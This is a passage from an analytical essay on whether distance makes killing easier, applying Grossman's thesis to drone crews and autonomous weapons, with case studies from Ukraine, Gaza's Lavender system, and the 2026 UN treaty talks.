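Campo asked more directly about killing. Of the 111 people he interviewed, 94 percent reported some psychological response to their first kill, but this includes satisfaction at having done the job well. About a third reported negative emotions. Responses varied greatly with the circumstances, which are compared below. Campo removed cases from this comparison in which a crew member's first strike was also one of the other events.

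| Event | Share reporting negative emotions |
|---|---|
| First strike | 28% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 53% |
| Actual or near damage to civilian property or surroundings | 67% |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 73% |

The groups below the first row were small, but their differences from the first strike were statistically significant. Crews seem to have suffered most when they had failed someone or nearly failed them. Support from colleagues may matter too. Negative responses to a first kill were rarer in squadrons that commonly socialized after a strike (15 percent, against 36 percent elsewhere).

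These interviews are good evidence against Grossman's prediction that people who kill at very long range suffer little or no trauma from it. They are weaker evidence against the harm claim, which says only that killing from further away does *less* harm to the killer. To test that, Campo would have needed to compare his interviewees with people who had killed at closer range, and he acknowledges that he had no comprehensive data for doing so.

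Many Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones work from cover within a few miles of the front, where Russian forces hunt them, and watch through the drone's own camera until it hits. They are much closer to the danger than a crew in Nevada, but still kill through a screen. The American and British findings may not apply to them, because their distress could come from fear as well as from killing, and their willingness to attack could come from self-defense as well as from distance.

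### Distress afterward and reluctance beforehand

Even severe distress after a strike would not show that the crew had been reluctant to fire, because people who find it easy to fire can still be distressed by the result.

*Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) retells a case described by Joseph Chapa, a philosopher and former Predator pilot. A pilot who was himself a parent waited hours for his target, a terrorist facilitator, to walk far enough away from the child who was with him, the target's own. The crew killed the man without harming the child. The child then went over to the remains and began to arrange them in the shape of a body, and the pilot asked for another crew to take over. The aftermath distressed him, but he had carried out the strike. His wait is evidence of concern for the child, but it doesn't establish that he was reluctant to kill the father.

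Chapa's example is a better reply to the charge of carelessness. Chapa and Dave Blair, another drone pilot, argue that crews can properly celebrate technical skill and a team's success, but that treating a kill as personal glory risks damaging the soul. On this view, how a crew thinks about killing matters more than the crew's distance from the target.

Careful crews can still kill civilians by mistake. In August 2021 an American crew watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, for several hours, longer than a jet pilot could have. They still mistook the water containers he was loading into his car for part of a bomb plot, and their strike killed him and nine other civilians. Reluctance to kill innocent people would not have prevented the strike while they believed he was a bomber.

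Eight of the 111 people Campo interviewed said they were uncomfortable with killing. Four of them had avoided a mission so as not to kill, two openly and two by quietly changing the flying schedule. An Air Force psychologist also told Campo that at least ten crew members had come off flying duties over four years because of an aversion to killing. Grossman had written that he could not find a single refusal at maximum range, so even these few cases contradict him.

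Campo's findings do not overturn the distance claim. Four people out of 111 is a low rate of avoidance, much as Grossman would expect at this range. But Campo only interviewed people who had killed at least once, which excluded anyone who had always refused. Without comparable figures for infantry or jet pilots, nobody can tell whether the true rate is unusually low.

Another 22 people, more than a third of those Campo asked about it, described delaying or refusing a strike because something did not feel right, and believed they had prevented civilian deaths. Their accounts are strong evidence that some crews exercise judgment, although people tend to remember the times their judgment was good. The same people might have fired without hesitation at a target they were sure was legitimate, so the accounts are weak evidence of a general resistance to killing.

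A better test would compare how often drone crews, jet pilots and soldiers on the ground refuse lawful orders to fire in similar circumstances. Counting missiles would not work, because nearby civilians and the rules of engagement can stop a strike even when the pilot wants to fire. Lee reports that a pilot may fire only once for every five or six times he begins seeking authorization. Treating that figure as a drone crew's "ratio of fire" would repeat the mistake of assuming that every soldier who did not shoot was unwilling to.

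### Can a distant crew be emotionally close?

Grossman's model can accommodate drone crews who find killing hard, because it treats physical and emotional distance as separate. If a hood makes it easier to kill a hostage in the same room, seeing someone's face clearly might make it harder to kill them from another continent. Blair and Karen House, a counselor who worked with drone crews, keep most of Grossman's account but replace physical distance with "cognitive distance", which depends on how clearly the crew can see a person and how long it watches them. An artillery crew may be physically closer than a drone crew to the people it kills but know almost nothing about them.

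Interviews by Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel, suggest the same. His book *On Killing Remotely* (2021) borrows its title from Grossman's and draws on hundreds of interviews with people involved in drone strikes. The Intercept describes an intelligence analyst who helped watch a man for six months and saw him walk his children to school every day. The analyst, also a father, was sure the man was a good parent and found the strike emotionally difficult. Another interviewee, who had followed targets for days at a time, wished they were strangers in a car and added, "Those shots are easy."

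That remark is especially useful because it compares two kinds of strike by the same person, using the same equipment at much the same physical distance. It also covers how hard the shot is, as well as how the person felt later. But it comes from one person, and Campo's larger set of interviews conflicts with it. Some of his crews had also tracked people for a long time before killing them, but none reported a personal connection or any particular response to those strikes. High-definition video made no reported difference either. Crew members may have been unwilling to admit such feelings to a fellow officer, or the cases that trouble people most may be the ones that appear in books.

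Blair and House noticed that crews found some strikes less traumatic the better they knew the target, which is harder to fit into the model. Learning that a man had raped children or beheaded prisoners could make killing him easier to accept. Blair and House therefore distinguish "tragic" enemies, such as conscripts, who become harder to kill as one gets to know them, from "malicious" ones, who become harder to kill only up to a point. In Grossman's terms, long observation can reduce one kind of emotional distance while increasing moral distance.

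This is plausible, but it makes the distance claim difficult to test. The model fits whether crews find it harder or easier to kill someone they have watched for weeks, because emotional closeness would explain the first result and moral distance the second. To test the claim, someone would have to predict which kind of distance will dominate and then measure whether crews hesitate. Blair and House mostly discuss trauma, so their observation bears more directly on the harm claim.

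Phelps recommends putting more social distance between crews and targets. He suggests using technical language for the people on the screen and dividing the work so that whoever watches a man with his family does not also have to fire the missile or watch the family grieve. This might well spare crews some distress, but if the distance claim is right, it would also make them more willing to kill.

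## Autonomous weapons and the removal of the human (2012 to 2026)

The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, defined autonomous weapons as weapons that select and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. The definition covers some fairly old devices. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that a modern anti-tank mine in a sense chooses its target, because it can tell a tractor from an armored vehicle. The Israeli Harpy flies around by itself until someone switches on an air-defense radar, then crashes into the radar.

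A Reaper is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew chooses what to hit. Most of the drones in Ukraine that use artificial intelligence are not autonomous either. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that their software takes over only for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has picked the target.

### The argument from Grossman

Grossman claims that resistance to killing falls with distance, from the bayonet to the bomb. Anyone who accepts this can extend it to conclude that people would feel no resistance to killing with a weapon that finds its own targets.

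Human Rights Watch made an argument of this kind in *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban. It argued that human emotions are among the best protections civilians have, and quoted the political scientist Armin Krishnan on "the natural inhibition of humans not to kill or hurt fellow human beings". Krishnan thought this inhibition was so strong that most people would rather die than kill. Grossman makes a very similar claim in *On Killing*, where he describes a resistance so strong that soldiers often "will die before they can overcome it".

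That argument depends only on the resistance claim. People have an inhibition against killing that machines lack, so giving the decision to a machine removes a safeguard, whether the machine is ten feet or ten miles from the victim.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, makes more use of the idea of distance. In *Army of None* (2018), he draws on Grossman's account of psychological distance and worries that autonomous weapons will lead their users to offload the moral burden of killing onto machines.

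### Arguments that do not need Grossman

Much of the case for a ban does not depend on Grossman being right. Christof Heyns, who followed Philip Alston as UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing by algorithm violates the victim's dignity even if a soldier would have fired without reluctance. Human Rights Watch itself focused its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, on dignity and on rights such as life, privacy and a remedy for victims.

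Another argument is about who is responsible for a wrongful death. Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, a commander who launches a weapon that kills unforeseeably, where nobody can observe it, is unlikely to face prosecution. Others hold that existing law already makes whoever deploys a weapon responsible for what follows.

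In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues that close combat requires a person to read intent and context. In August 2009, he was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person is still needed to judge, for example, whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

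This is an odd example for the argument, since human judgment failed. Reluctance to kill would not have helped much either, since Ramos believed he was looking at the enemy. His story better supports the argument about accountability, because he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually kill unlawfully less often than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait to identify a target before firing, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It does not panic or take revenge for a dead friend. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that violated them.

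Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army mental-health survey in Iraq. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. These are attitudes and admissions from one hard war, but they do show that a human presence is little guarantee of humane treatment.

Grossman's model gives Arkin some support, because it counts contempt and the wish for revenge as emotional distance. A machine lacks the human resistance to killing, but it also lacks the hatred that overcomes that resistance. We cannot tell from the model which of these differences matters more.

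The answer also depends on what the machine replaces. Kramer reports that some experts think armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary artillery shell falls without any check on what is underneath. A drone that could reliably recognize a school bus would be better than that shell, though it might still be worse than a careful soldier.

Arkin's case depends on the engineering working, and he has supported a moratorium until it does. It also assumes that whoever owns the machine wants it to obey the law. A soldier can refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but an army that wanted them shot could leave the governor out of its machines.

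### Who is left on the scale

Grossman's scale describes what a human killer sees, hears and feels, so it does not apply to a machine. Describing an autonomous weapon as infinitely distant from its victim is only a metaphor. The scale can apply to the people who design the weapon, order its use or supervise it.

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know who will die, when, or whether anyone will, which makes launching it more like laying a mine than firing a rifle. Grossman thinks that uncertainty and not seeing a victim make killing easier. His distance claim therefore predicts that people will be more willing to launch such a weapon than to shoot the same victims themselves. No published experiment or military record has established whether they are.

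The size of the effect would depend on which human task the software took over. A gunner shelling a grid square already sees nobody, so autonomy adds little distance. A Reaper crew watches its targets for a long time, which might give someone a reason to hesitate, and replacing the crew with software would remove that observation. Grossman's claim, when extended to autonomous weapons, is therefore strongest as an argument against replacing remote crews, whom critics once accused of being too distant.

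Grossman's view of training raises another problem for the argument that autonomous weapons remove a human reluctance to kill. If realistic drills have already overcome most of soldiers' resistance to killing in combat, as he holds, replacing soldiers with machines would remove little more. A defender could reply that soldiers trained to shoot armed men on sight may still balk at shooting a family. That is plausible, and it is what campaigners care about most, but a reluctance to kill civilians is a much narrower safeguard than the general resistance to killing that Grossman claims.

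The claim that soldiers resist killing could even count in favor of autonomous weapons. Marshall and Grossman both treated a soldier's failure to fire as a problem for the army to fix. A general who believed that most riflemen could not bring themselves to shoot would have a good reason to buy weapons that always fire.

If instead Engen is right and the inborn resistance was never strong, the argument in *Losing Humanity* can no longer rely on a natural inhibition against killing, but soldiers may still show mercy because of how they grew up or what they believe. In *Army of None*, Scharre gives an example from Afghanistan in 2004. His sniper team was hiding on a mountainside when a girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats, scouting for the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon afterward. Scharre thinks the laws of war may have permitted the team to shoot her because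 she was taking part in hostilities, but nobody on the team suggested it.

A machine that followed the law perfectly might have killed her. The story doesn't show whether the men's restraint was inborn or learned, but that hardly matters to the argument for keeping humans in control. Arkin could answer that an engineer can write a rule against attacking children. That rule would work only if the software could recognize a child and somebody had anticipated the case.

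### People who approve a machine's targets

Many armies have a person approve the software's targets before a strike. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon, but that person may still be morally distant from the targets.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The six intelligence officers he interviewed said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. A sample check had found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

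Another officer had more trust in the statistics than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The officer said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The first half of that answer is almost exactly Arkin's argument, and the second half sounds like moral disengagement, because it shifts responsibility to the machine. Mary Cummings, a former F-18 pilot, had already warned in the 2000s that automation could act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions.

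The Lavender case cannot show how much the software contributed to the ease of approving targets, because an officer with a paper list and the same 20 seconds might have approved just as many targets. The officers also told Abraham that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war. Orders, anger after the October 7 attacks and the pressure to produce targets could all have made approval easier.

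Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested deference more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulation, volunteers saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion. Its advice was random, but volunteers changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell substantially.

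This is good evidence that people will give up a correct judgment about a life-or-death question because a machine disagrees. It doesn't show that machines make people more willing to kill, because the random advice pushed some participants toward firing and others away from it, and nobody was in any danger.

A human who only approves decisions may also protect the institution more than the victim. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews research on people who work with drone swarms and cites findings that a supervisor needs real power to intervene, adequate information, self-control and the right intentions. Without these, the person nearest the machine becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame for other people's decisions. An officer with 20 seconds to decide has the power to refuse but very little information to base a refusal on.

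### Moral injury with less control

The claim that killing from further away harms the killer less seems to favor autonomous weapons, since letting a machine make the decision should do the least harm. Some ethicists argue that armies have a duty to use remote and autonomous systems partly for this reason.

Longo disagrees, arguing that physical removal does not reliably produce moral distance and that distance and screens can add to the moral weight. Operators may see people in close detail but have no way to help them. Drawing on Enemark, Longo adds that operators lack the "moral permission" that soldiers usually feel when they are in danger themselves.

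Reduced control can then make matters worse. A constant flow of data encourages operators to feel in command, but a jammed sensor can leave them powerless at a critical moment. They can feel remorse even when nobody broke a rule and nobody holds them responsible. If they come to think the criteria built into the system are unfair, they may stop trusting the organization that told them to rely on it.

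Longo writes mainly about disaster response, and the evidence about closeness comes from drone crews who fired the missiles themselves. That evidence applies best to someone who supervises an armed swarm on live video and cannot stop it in time. It applies less well to someone who launches a drone with no radio link, because the drone sends back no video. That person could be spared much of the distress, at least until they learn from the news who died.

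### Killings in Ukraine

Reports of such launches now come from both sides in Ukraine. The earlier reported launch was a test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and struck Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the number of deaths at two or more.

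The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with an obvious interest in advertising what drones can do. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official policy forbids using AI in the final stage of an interception. Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who never has to pick out his victims might be expected to talk this way, but a single remark by a manufacturer proves little about how the operators felt.

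The evidence for the later case is better, because investigators have the wreckage. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew toward a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. Kramer reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts found that drones in these attacks had no antennas and carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer. People had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where its software was to find the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a targeting system.

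Sparrow doubts that this drone was fully autonomous. He told Jacobin that people had decided to attack gas cylinders, picked the service station and launched the weapon. The drone probably does meet the definition above, because its software made the final selection. But Sparrow is right that the important moral choice came earlier. Whoever sent explosives to a gas station in a city could expect people to be there, and any resistance they had to killing did not stop them.

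A pilot watching through a camera might have turned away when Bubynets ran, but UN investigators found in 2025 that Russian drone pilots in Kherson had repeatedly attacked civilians they could see on live video.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The mandate of its latest expert group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. By then, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

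The review conference in Geneva that November had to decide whether to begin talks. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, delegates were still considering a proposal at around 2 a.m. on the final night to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by 3:30.

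On November 21 the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called it watered down. Under the consensus rule, any state can still block a treaty in 2028, and some observers want to move the effort to another forum.

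Psychological distance had no visible part in any of this. Farge, ABC News and Løvold report arguments about human control, civilian safety, accountability and the legal status of the text, but mention neither Grossman nor the idea that distance makes killing easier. The drafting discussions early in the year were similar. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records calls to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation's demand to prohibit any system that does not allow meaningful human control. The disputed wording did not depend on psychological distance, though delegates may have raised it in private.

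Grossman's claim could become relevant if states ever have to define human control. A rule that required only a person's approval before each strike would permit the 20-second check the Israeli officer described. To exclude it, negotiators would have to specify how much the person must know about the target and how much time they must be given to refuse.
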